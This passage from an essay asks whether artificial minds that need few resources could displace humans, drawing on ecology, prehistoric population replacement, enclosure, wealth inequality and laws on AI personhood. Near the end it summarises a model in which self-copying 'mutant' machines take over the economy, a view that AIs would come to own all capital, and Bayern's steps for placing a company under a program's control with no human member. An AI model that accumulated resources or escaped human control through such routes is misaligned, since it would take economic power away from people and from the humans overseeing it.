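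In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the power plants and lines Texas would need to supply 371 announced data centre projects, which together could draw up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October. That is about a tenth of the average price per kWh that American households pay now, and adds $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. With the weather of other recent years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

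About two thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new power lines. The increase depends heavily on where companies can build power plants, and falls to 0.92 cents when the model allows new gas plants next to the data centres. The estimate assumes that companies complete every project they have announced, which is unlikely. However, cutting the announced demand to a quarter lowers the wholesale part of the increase only from 1.12 cents to 0.67 cents.

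These increases burden poor households, but they are far from pricing people out of electricity. They happen because the supply of electricity, though not fixed, grows slowly. According to the Rutgers researchers, a power plant takes six to seven years to build and a data centre only two to three, so households can face higher prices for as long as data centres keep multiplying faster than power plants.

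## Have people lost land before to those who got more from it?

In Korinek's model, machines displace humans because they can live on less of what the land produces. Ecologists have a similar rule for plants and animals that compete for food. In some partly similar cases from human history, newcomers fed more people from the same land or paid its owner more rent.

### The R* rule

Suppose two kinds of algae live in a lake where phosphorus is the only nutrient in short supply. One can maintain its numbers with 2 micrograms of phosphorus per litre of water, and the other needs 5. While the water holds 10, both multiply and use up phosphorus. Once the level drops below 5, the second alga dies faster than it reproduces, but the first keeps multiplying until the level falls to 2. The second eventually disappears.

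The American ecologist David Tilman used the symbol R* for the lowest level of a resource at which a species can maintain its numbers. His R* rule predicts that when several species depend on one limiting resource, the species with the lowest R* drives out the rest. Most of the evidence comes from plankton experiments, whose results have often matched the prediction.

In a simple version of the theory,

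R* = mK / (r − m)

Here r is the fastest rate at which the species can reproduce, m is its death rate, and K is the resource level at which it reproduces at half its fastest rate. If r is 1, K is 8 and m is 0.2, then R* is 2. Halving the death rate lowers R* to about 0.9, although the species feeds exactly as before. A species can therefore win by needing less food, finding food more easily or dying less often.

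Two species can both survive if different resources limit them. For example, two algae can coexist when one runs short of nitrogen first and the other runs short of phosphorus, provided that each uses relatively more of the nutrient that limits it, because each then holds back its own growth more than its rival's. Species can also survive by living in different places. People can also copy newcomers' methods, marry the newcomers, or ask a court to keep them off the land.

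### Neanderthals needed slightly more food

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Froehle and Churchill (2009), in *Energetic Competition Between Neandertals and Anatomically Modern Humans*, estimated how much food each group needed. They used the body mass of 26 Neanderthals and 39 early modern humans, along with reconstructed temperatures for the places where they lived. Their formula for a man's energy use at rest, in kilocalories (kcal) a day, is

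14.7 × mass in kg − 5.6 × average temperature in °C + 735

They then multiplied the result by an activity level, which was 2.5 for men in cold climates. The average Neanderthal man weighed 77.6 kg, about 9 kg more than the average modern man. In the same cold place, he would have needed about 330 kcal more a day because of the extra weight.

Froehle and Churchill estimated that Neanderthals needed 3 to 9% more energy than modern humans across climates and sexes. The estimate assumes that both groups were equally active, and the figure for women in cold climates comes from only two Neanderthal skeletons. Froehle and Churchill trusted the comparison between the two groups more than their absolute numbers, which they warned were imprecise.

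They also calculated that four modern men and four modern women would together have needed 1,500 to 2,000 kcal a day less than eight Neanderthals, which might have been enough to nurse three or four infants. But men account for most of that saving. If they shared no food with mothers, the women would have saved only 400 to 600 kcal a day, about enough for one infant.

Even a tiny difference in birth or death rates could matter over thousands of years. If the modern human population had grown 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the Neanderthal population, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would have risen about 150-fold in 5,000 years.

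Smaller bodies were practical only because modern humans had other ways to keep warm and kill prey. Froehle and Churchill point to weapons that hunters could throw from a distance and to better-tailored clothes, for which the evidence is bone awls and, later, eyed needles. Clothes that keep people from freezing would lower R* even if nobody ate less.

### Did lower needs drive out the Neanderthals?

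Climate change is the main rival explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. But they had lived in Europe and western Asia for over 200,000 years, according to Scientific American's *Twilight of the Neandertals* (2009), so they had already survived long periods of severe cold.

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar environments. Neanderthals could have kept their range across Europe during a milder period, but the archaeological record shows that they did not. TerraDaily's *Competition may have done in Neanderthals* reports that the researchers concluded the last Neanderthals survived in southern Spain because modern humans had settled elsewhere. *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans* (Fabre, Condemi and colleagues, 2011) analysed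 599 isotope measurements, which give clues to what an individual ate, and concluded that the two groups had similar diets while the climate was getting worse.

This evidence makes competition plausible, but it doesn't show that lower needs decided the outcome. The blog post *Non-zero sum transitions in the human past* (2011) discusses a study in *Science* that estimated a tenfold rise in western Europe's population when modern humans replaced Neanderthals. Needing 8% less food would let the same territory feed only about 9% more people. If the tenfold estimate is roughly right, modern humans must have got far more food from the land. With those numbers, they could also have absorbed the Neanderthals. People outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so some absorption happened.

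### Farmers needed less land but more work

The first farmers, who began growing cereals about 12,000 years ago, got more food from each hectare than foragers but probably less from each hour of work. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, used records of more recent societies with only hand tools to estimate that farming yielded 1,041 kcal per hour of work and foraging 1,662. The farming figure accounts for time spent grinding grain and for grain lost in storage or kept for seed.

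The foraging figures vary widely between societies. But most of the likely errors make early farming look better compared with foraging than it was, because modern crops yield much more than the first ones did, and farmers have since taken the best foraging land.

Foragers typically live at about one person per ten square kilometres, though rich coasts can support many more. Simple farming can support at least several people per square kilometre. Farmers could therefore live on much less land per person, even if they each needed as much food as foragers did.

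Bowles explains why a forager might plant a little grain anyway. She might average 1,662 kcal an hour but spend the last hour of her day collecting scattered seeds that yield 700 kcal. It makes sense for her to farm during that hour instead, but not during her best hours, so this cannot explain why whole societies came to depend on farming.

He suggests that farming spread because it gave farmers more people and better weapons, which let them take over their neighbours' land. Settled parents did not have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they could have more of them. Stored grain and livestock were worth stealing, which gave farmers a reason to make better weapons.

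Foragers lost land to the first farmers, many of whom were smaller and sicker than the people they displaced. Bowles noted in New Scientist (2011) that this could have come from living close to each other and to their animals rather than from a shortage of food.

### How complete was the replacement?

DNA from ancient skeletons can show whether local people took up farming or farmers moved in. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace, Diekmann and colleagues, 2019) analysed DNA from 6 foragers and 67 people from the farming period. After farming reached Britain around 4000 BC, people there had on average about 74% of their ancestry from farmers who originally came from around the Aegean Sea.

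Most of the other 26% came from continental rather than British foragers. The continental foragers had mixed with the farmers' ancestors before the farmers crossed the Channel. Brace and colleagues found clear signs of recent mixing only in western Scotland.

Denmark's foragers kept their land for more than a thousand years after farming reached central Europe. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, suggest that rich fishing grounds may have supported enough foragers to keep farmers away, and that the foragers may have been used to fighting. Farmers arrived about 5,900 years ago and abruptly replaced them. Only some of the later farmers had detectable ancestry from Danish foragers, and it made up less than about a tenth of their total ancestry. How the foragers disappeared is unknown. A man buried at Dragsholm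 had a forager's ancestry but a farmer's diet and grave goods, so at least one forager adapted.

Foragers lasted longest where farming worked badly. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde and colleagues, 2026) found that in the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, people with about 50% forager ancestry persisted 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe. Women from farming communities had joined them. The researchers attribute this persistence to marshes that were full of wild food but unsuitable for crops, according to Archaeology's *How Hunter-Gatherers Persisted in Northwestern Europe’s Wetlands* (2026). This fits the rule that competitors can survive if they depend on different resources.

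There were other exceptions. The population around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine showed continuity for over 4,000 years, according to *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports that foragers and farmers there mixed repeatedly over three millennia. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* notes that the Baltic region changed to farming gradually, with few or no incoming farmers. People there seem to have kept their land by learning to farm it.

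### The farmers lost their land too

The farmers who took Denmark kept it for only about a thousand years. Migrants whose ancestors came largely from the steppe north of the Black Sea then replaced them. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that local farmers contributed only 3 to 18% of the later population's ancestry. In Britain, Olalde and colleagues found that migrants replaced 90 to 100% of the farmers' ancestry. The wetland people had contributed 13 to 18% of the ancestry of the group most of these migrants came from.

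Lower needs are unlikely to explain the change in Denmark. The newcomers' genes suggest they were taller than the farmers, so each of them probably ate more. Chemical traces in bones show no clear change in diet, although the newcomers did clear land for permanent pasture. Allentoft and colleagues point instead to evidence of violence, and to plague, which may have reduced the local population before the newcomers arrived.

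### English enclosure

In more recent cases, people lost land through the law. Before enclosure, an English farmer might own a dozen narrow strips scattered across the village's open fields, and villagers shared pastures and meadows. Enclosure replaced this system with separate private farms. At first it required everyone's agreement, but in the eighteenth century the owners of three quarters of a village's land by value could get an act of Parliament to enclose it without the others' consent, according to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*. For example, three landlords with 80% of the land by value could overrule thirty villagers who owned the rest.

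*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) estimates the effects of enclosure by 1830. Comparing enclosed villages with others could mislead, because villages with more to gain were more likely to apply. But each application also had to satisfy a committee of members of Parliament, usually local ones. The paper uses the success rate of nearby villages with similar representation to predict whether a village would get its enclosure act, which helps to separate the effect of enclosure from the reasons for seeking it.

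Heldring and colleagues found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% in villages where applying for it was a realistic option. Many other villages had already enclosed much of their land and had little left to gain. The estimated average effect across all villages was about 10 to 11%, which is closer to the earlier view of the economic historian Robert Allen, who found only a slight gain in output.

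Farmers on enclosed land could plant turnips or rotate crops without persuading the whole village, and enclosure also brought better roads. Records of charity-owned land show that rents rose by about 25%.

Land ownership became much less equal after enclosure. Heldring and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. It rose by 0.22. The average was 0.74, and adding 0.22 to that would leave a few owners with almost all the land, so the typical effect was probably smaller. Their research brief for the Cato Institute (2023) cites earlier work on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21% in enclosed villages and did not change in the others. Enclosure was expensive, and owners who could not borrow may have had to sell. Some villagers also lost customary rights to use land and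 received no compensation.

More people left the enclosed villages, and by 1851 those who left were more likely than other migrants to live in industrial areas. This partly supports Karl Marx's argument that enclosure drove people off the land to supply factories with workers. But enclosed villages tended to be closer to industrial areas, and people who left them were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing. These comparisons cover migrants in general, so they cannot show whether the families who lost land ended up richer or poorer.

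### The Highland Clearances

From the second half of the eighteenth century until the 1850s, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted many of their tenants because sheep farmers would pay more rent. Most tenants had no long lease, so they had little legal defence. The owners of the Sutherland estate moved thousands of people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast, where they were supposed to live partly by fishing. Other Highlanders emigrated to Canada or Australia, or moved to cities such as Glasgow. Parliament gave tenants of small Highland farms secure tenure in 1886, after most of these families had been forced out.

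A sheep farm could pay more rent even if it produced less, as an example with invented figures shows:

| | Fifty tenant families | One sheep farm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | £1,000 | £600 |
| Cost of workers and other expenses | £900 | £300 |
| Left for rent | £100 | £300 |

Replacing the tenants with a sheep farmer reduces output by 40% and triples the rent. To match the farmer's offer, each family would have to live on £14 a year instead of £18, which they can't do if £18 is already the least they can survive on.

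Each shepherd might need as much to live on as each tenant had, but a sheep farm needs far fewer people. The Clearances are therefore a closer parallel to low-need persons than enclosure is, because a landlord who replaced human tenants with artificial minds would also save most of the cost of supporting those who work the land.

### What decided each case?

| Who gained land | Did they need less? | Did they get more from it? | Force, disease or law |
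|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Neanderthals | 3–8% less food each | Probably much more food | Unknown |
| Farmers, from foragers | Less land each, but more work | More food | Force is possible |
| Steppe migrants, from Danish farmers | Probably not | No clear evidence | Signs of violence and plague |
| Large English landowners | No | Higher yields and rents | Law |
| Highland sheep farmers | Far fewer people to support | More rent, not necessarily more output | Law and eviction |

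Needing less food per person may have helped modern humans, but a larger population probably mattered more. The Danish farmers lost their land to people who probably needed more food than they did. In Scotland, the landlord's right to evict was decisive. If the fifty families in the example had owned their valley, they would have turned the sheep farmer down, because farming it would have brought each family £20 a year and renting it to him only £6.

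Human landowners might well accept an offer from artificial minds, since the rent in Korinek's model is far higher than what the sheep farmer offered. People who own no land would be in the position of the Highland tenants. Even owners would need the law to keep protecting their property. It did not protect Native Americans' property when the United States broke up land that tribes had held in common.

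## Would an early lead last?

Suppose two people each earn 100 a year. One is an unenhanced human who needs 50 to live on, and the other is an artificial person who needs 5. If they spend only what they need, the human saves 50 a year and the artificial person saves 95. If both start with nothing and earn the same return, the artificial person will always own 1.9 times as much as the human, because compound interest increases both fortunes by the same factor.

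The artificial person might not even catch up with a human who has a head start. At a return of 5% a year, a human who begins with 900, or nine years' income, stays ahead forever.

Lower needs matter much more when incomes are low:

| Income of each | Human saves | Artificial person saves | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 995 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 50 | 95 | 1.9 |
| 55 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 45 | −5 | 40 | none |

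At an income of 45, the human has to take 5 a year out of savings. Someone with 100 invested at 5% can do that indefinitely, but someone with 50 runs out after about 14 years.

### What makes fortunes diverge

The ratio between two fortunes grows without limit only if one keeps growing faster than the other. If one grows by 6% a year and the other by 5%, the ratio doubles every 73 years. Patience has a larger effect. If both owners earn 5% but one spends half of that return, the ratio doubles every 29 years. For large fortunes, the cost of staying alive hardly changes either figure.

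Copying can also widen the wealth gap between groups. Suppose the artificial person can save enough in five years to buy a computer for a copy, and each copy saves at the same rate. Their number then grows by 20% a year, so one person becomes about 38 in twenty years, roughly the time a human takes to raise one child. The copies also push wages down towards the level at which needing fewer resources matters most.

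In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that AI will make fortunes diverge even among humans. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Piketty thought the rich save more because they spend a smaller share of their income on subsistence. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because people with very high incomes save more than people with high incomes, and neither group spends much on subsistence.

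They think Piketty was wrong that saving by the rich tended to increase inequality in the past. Ten carpenters gain a lot from their tenth hammer and very little from their thirtieth. So when rich people saved more, each extra machine earned less, while workers with better equipment earned more, which limited inequality. But if robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and this limit disappears.

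The Gini coefficient of American incomes is now 0.42, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation it might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Higher returns for the rich would raise it further. Small investors usually can't buy into private companies, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. However, AI could narrow the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings.

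Most families also own few of the assets that robot factories would need. Homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and most of a home's value comes from the building or from being close to other people, neither of which a robot factory needs. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so it might be a long time before owning some of them protects humans. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

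### Who would inherit the earth?

Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving and taking risk in this way.

The right amount of risk is less than one might think. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double in a year or to lose 60%. Its average return is 20%, but someone who puts all their money into it every year will typically lose about 11% a year, because a doubling followed by a 60% loss leaves 80% of the original sum. Someone who puts in a third of their money each year will typically gain about 3% a year. The *Kelly rule* is to invest the fraction that gives the highest long-run growth, which here is one third.

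Their list does not include needing fewer resources, but artificial persons might still do well on the factors it does include. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that AI would be more patient than humans, and Trammell and Patel think AI agents may find it much easier to commit to a plan. Humans can already use family trusts to stop their heirs from spending an inheritance quickly. Such trusts would matter more after full automation, because an heir who wasted the money could not earn it back by working.

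A spending requirement may matter little when returns are high. American charitable foundations, for example, must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that spends 5% barely grows if it earns 6%, but grows by over 40% a year if it earns 50%.

### Objections to permanent divergence

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income could rise to 60% or 70% and then stop rising. Investors add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Faster progress raises the amount a machine must earn, because better machines make existing ones obsolete sooner. If investors want a 5% return, a $100,000 robot that loses 10% of its value in a year must earn $15,000 that year. If it loses 30%, the rate that a study cited by Trammell and Patel found for AI chips, it must earn $35,000.

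This is a good objection to the claim that capital will receive all income. But owners could keep a lasting lead without receiving all of it, and a 70% share would still favour them heavily. Krugman (2026) says in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that labour's share of American income was falling rapidly even before the AI boom and is now set to fall faster.

Artificial persons can also become obsolete. If a newer model does the same work with a fifth of the resources, the older one is at the same kind of disadvantage as the human. It might upgrade itself, or live on its investments if it can legally own any. Otherwise its early lead in wages could be very short, since AI companies now replace their models within months.

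Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), objects to the assumption that humans would go on owning most capital. He expects AIs to end up with all of it if they are allowed to own property, because the best returns would go to AIs that seek them. Trammell and Patel assume that the best AI advisers would make everyone's investment decisions. If so, a human could earn as much as an artificial person with the same amount to invest. But this would hold only if humans could get advisers that were as good as those artificial persons use and that acted in their clients' interests. Humans who could not follow an adviser's reasoning would find it hard to check whether the adviser was acting in their interests.

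In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey humans and today's property laws. He also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they can provide everyone with food, clothes and every service. Zvi would happily let other people own galaxies in exchange for a much longer and richer life, but warns that great wealth tends to turn into power.

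### How long have family fortunes lasted?

Historical family records show how quickly an ordinary advantage fades. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compares taxpayers in Florence in 2011 with people who had the same surnames in a tax survey of 1427. It covers about 800 surnames, shared by 52,000 of the modern taxpayers. Taxpayers whose namesakes were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned 5% more than those whose namesakes were at the 10th. The same comparison for property wealth gave a difference of 12%.

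Even 5% is surprisingly high. In modern Florence, a parent who earns 10% more than another has children who earn about 4.6% more on average. If every generation had kept 46% of the gap, less than a millionth of it would remain after the roughly twenty generations since 1427. To leave about 5%, each generation must have kept about 85% on average. Barone and Mocetti found that surnames predicted income much better in 1427 than in 2005, which suggests that social mobility was lower in the past.

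Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent, but when Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link between generations as strong as the real one. Families that left Florence or died out are a bigger problem, because the estimate for earnings would fall by more than half if those families had kept no advantage.

The estimates also imply that the original gap in earnings was roughly three to one, so nearly all of it disappeared over six centuries.

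In *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) studied the wealth at death of 18,869 people with rare surnames and found that family wealth was still correlated five generations apart. Gregory Clark has proposed that about 75% of a family's status passes to the next generation almost everywhere, according to the review *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness*. If that rate applied to wealth, a family ten times as rich as average would still be 73% richer than average after five generations and 14% richer after ten. At the 46% rate from modern Florence, it would be only 5% richer after five.

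Clark's figure may be too high for most families. Barone and Mocetti cite an objection by Raj Chetty and colleagues that comparing distinctive surnames mostly measures how fast ethnic or other groups converge, and that groups can converge more slowly than individual families do.

### What wars and revolutions changed

Trammell and Patel think that AI might prevent the shocks that used to break up fortunes. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality have mostly come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. If he is right, a more stable world would let leads last longer.

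But shocks that destroy fortunes do not always end a family's advantage. The economists Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson studied white Southern families after the American Civil War. Slaveholders lost much more wealth than other Southerners who had been equally rich, because emancipation ended their claim to own people. Yet their sons had almost caught up with those other families' sons by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up by 1940. Marriage and connections to other elite families seem to have helped.

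Alberto Alesina and colleagues found something similar in China, where the Communists confiscated land and later closed many schools and universities. The revolutions made people more equal at first, but people whose grandparents belonged to the elite before 1949 now earn about 16% more than others and have about 11% more years of schooling. *Social Mobility and Political Regimes*, which covers Hungary during and after communism, finds that one group of traditionally high-status surnames kept about 80% of its advantage among inventors from each generation to the next, and about 71% among people listed in *Who's Who*.

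These families passed on more than money. In *The inheritance of social status*, Clark (2023) followed 422,374 people in England from 1600 to 2022 and found that compulsory schooling and later support for poor families had no measurable effect on how strongly status ran in families. He concludes that the pattern fits genetic inheritance. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* replies that he leaves out cultural transmission, so the effects he attributes to genes could come from what parents teach their children. Both explanations fit the Chinese and American cases, where families largely kept their skills and connections after their property was confiscated.

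Ordinary families' advantages also shrink through regression to the mean. Very successful people usually combine ability with luck, and their children inherit only part of the ability and none of the luck. Members of successful families also marry people from less successful ones. This historical evidence may not apply to artificial persons, because a copy starts with all of the original's abilities and can also inherit its investment plan. Augmented humans would fall in between, because their children would still differ from them, but parents could buy the same augmentation for every generation.

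### Would enhancement spread?

An advantage that anyone can buy may not last long. But Korinek and Stiglitz fear that the rich would buy enhanced intelligence first and widen their lead, partly because each would worry about being overtaken by other rich people. Everyone else would have to rely on technology in the public domain. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this to healthcare, noting that people in the richest countries live about two thirds longer than people in the least developed ones.

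The size of the gap depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose the free version is always twenty years behind the best, about the length of a patent. If the technology improves by 5% a year, the best version is 2.7 times as good as the free one. If it improves by 20% a year, the best is 38 times as good. In both cases the ratio stays the same, so a fixed delay creates a permanent lead that doesn't grow. The lead would grow if progress kept accelerating, or if the enhanced used their extra earnings to buy assets that kept others from ever catching up.

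The philosopher Allen Buchanan is more optimistic. He argues that useful technologies tend to spread, as mobile phones did, and that some enhancements would become more valuable to their users as other people adopted them. Literacy is an example, because writing is more useful when others can read.

This argument seems stronger for intelligence than for lower needs. If my neighbour becomes a better scientist, I may benefit from her discoveries. But if she learns to live on half as much food, she can accept a lower wage than I can, and if everyone learns to do so, all our wages may fall. The first people to lower their needs would gain the most, but in a Malthusian economy the gain would eventually disappear.

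Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how quickly countries adopted fifteen technologies over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. A lead that rests only on access to a technology might therefore last one or two generations. But a technology's arrival in a country doesn't mean most people there can afford it. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had begun adopting new technologies sooner after their invention, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they used them had grown.

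Catching up may also become harder. Poor countries have grown fast by importing equipment that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this growth to slow or stop once machines can do the work, because underused labour would no longer make up for a lack of capital.

### Embryo screening today

Embryo screening is one of the few forms of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. In 2025 the American company Orchid charged $2,500 to sequence an embryo's genome, and Herasight charged up to $50,000 for a service that included predictions of intelligence. Parents also pay for in vitro fertilisation, which often costs $15,000 or more per attempt in the United States. British clinics are not allowed to select embryos based on predictions of intelligence.

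These prices exclude most families, but the benefit is small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 cm of height. That IQ gain is too small to create anything like a separate species, even if rich families bought it in every generation. Better predictions, or direct editing of many genes, could change this.

Screening would do even less to lower people's needs. Choosing the shortest of ten embryos would make a person about 2.5 cm shorter, a sixth of the reduction that Liao and colleagues considered, and might lower the person's food needs by about 3%. Rich parents might pay for intelligence or health, but they have little reason to pay for lower needs. Lower needs would be most valuable to people whose wages barely cover food and rent. Augmentation that lowers needs might therefore spread first among the poor,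 or among workers whose employers pay for it.

### Altering oneself to keep up

For people in that position, adopting the technology might not feel like a free choice. The human in the first example needs 50 a year, so at an income of 45 she loses 5 a year. An augmentation that lowered all her needs by 18% would reduce them to 41, and she could save 4 a year instead. Someone with no savings would have to accept the augmentation or find help.

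It would also not protect her for long. If wages fell by 10% a year, they would drop from 50 to 41 in about two years. No plausible change to the human body would let her compete with an artificial person who needs 5. She could keep up only by becoming an upload, which Korinek and Stiglitz also list as a dystopian option.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined uploaded minds that can copy and modify themselves and that compete for resources. An upload that spends time on jokes, music or friendship has less time for work, so it may lose out to one that has removed its interest in them. Others might replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better. After enough replacements, the economy could be highly productive but contain nobody who was conscious or enjoyed anything.

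People value music and humour today partly because these helped their ancestors to attract partners and allies. Bostrom pointed out that uploads might find ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources, such as letting others inspect their code. Uploads could then lose music and humour, but this is not inevitable even if competition continues. Friendship may make teams more productive, and Hanson expected uploads to keep comforts that increase output enough to cover their cost. Owners of capital could also afford comforts that don't, though their share of total wealth would shrink if others reinvested more.

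Conversion would therefore close the gap between low-need persons and everyone else only in a limited sense. A family that converted could keep its place in the economy. Its descendants would need as little as their competitors, but they might have given up much of what the family wanted the income for.

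## Does it matter who may own property?

Suppose an artificial mind earns $3 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run. If a company owns it, the remaining $2.50 goes to the company's shareholders. A million such minds working around the clock would make them about $22 billion a year in profit. The shareholders get rich because the minds need so little, and other people may lose their jobs, but all the gains and losses go to humans.

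If the law let the minds own property and make contracts, they could keep the $22 billion. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 5 million acres of American farmland a year, about 0.6% of the total. Shareholders could buy the same land, but they also retire, pay for weddings and leave money to heirs who spend it, so much of their income reaches other people. Artificial minds might reinvest nearly all of their income.

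Even if competition drove the minds' pay down to their running cost, landowners would still collect rent. Minds that can't own property could never collect that rent, which is why one of Korinek's three conditions for human survival is that machines have no property rights.

Keeping artificial minds as property protects humans only if the owners stay in control. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them from normal ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, the economy produces only machines, and human consumption falls to zero. AI is an input to production in this model, not a legal person, so denying it property rights would not prevent this result.

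### Which laws deny AI personhood?

Artificial minds can't currently own property in their own names, and several American states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho was first, in 2022. Its law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee followed. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, including the kind that corporations have.

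More states may join them. By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted such laws, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September.

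An Ohio bill would bar AI from owning property or directly managing human employees, according to BeInCrypto. Its sponsors are mostly worried about blame, not competition for land. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) explains that the bill aims to stop people from escaping responsibility by saying that the AI did it. The bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid marriage to them. It was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

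The Regulatory Review objects that these laws settle the question of AI personhood permanently while research on AI cognition continues. "Permanently" seems too strong, since a legislature can repeal an ordinary law whenever a majority wants to. For the same reason, the laws are weak protection for humans over several generations.

The European Union considered the opposite policy and dropped it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it could let manufacturers avoid liability. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI did not need legal personality, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not provide for it.

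### Companies run by AI

A ban on AI personhood does not stop an AI from running a company, because the company is the legal person. Idaho's law explicitly preserves the status of existing kinds of corporation.

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may go further. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes draft legislation for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). These companies would start as tests under state supervision, but the draft would exempt many of the records they give regulators from public disclosure, making it harder for outsiders to learn how much they own. Nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature by mid-November 2026.

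In June 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei announced a proposal for a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would run and which would not need human shareholders, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. BusinessDay points out that the proposal makes the company a legal person, not the AI. That distinction matters when someone wants to sue, but much less for the accumulation of wealth, because an AI that decides how an ownerless company spends its money has most of an owner's powers.

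The bill required more human involvement than Milei's announcement suggested. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. When the company was set up, a human founder would also have unlimited liability for its obligations.

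*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that senators raised concerns about liability, money laundering and jobs at a hearing in June. The government retreated in August, while the bill was still in a Senate committee. According to *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026), the new version will require a responsible human or legal person, which rules out a company with no human involvement. But a legal person can be another company, so one AI-run company might be able to take responsibility for another unless the final text requires a human somewhere in the chain.

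American law might already allow something similar without any new legislation. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out the method in two articles in 2014 and 2015:

1. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, which is the LLC's equivalent of a shareholder.
2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
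3. She transfers money and computers to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The program is still not a legal person, but it controls one, and no human has a claim to the profits. An LLC without members normally has to dissolve after 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule under a model law that many states have adopted. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would be unlikely to accept a reading that legislators never intended. Two companies that own each other avoid the problem, because each is the other's member and no human member is needed.

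Scherer is probably right that a judge would resist, especially if the company had harmed someone. But a judge rules only when somebody brings a case, and a company that pays its bills might operate for years before anyone brought one.

### The case for limited rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans would be safer if advanced AI could make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The table shows an example with invented payoffs.

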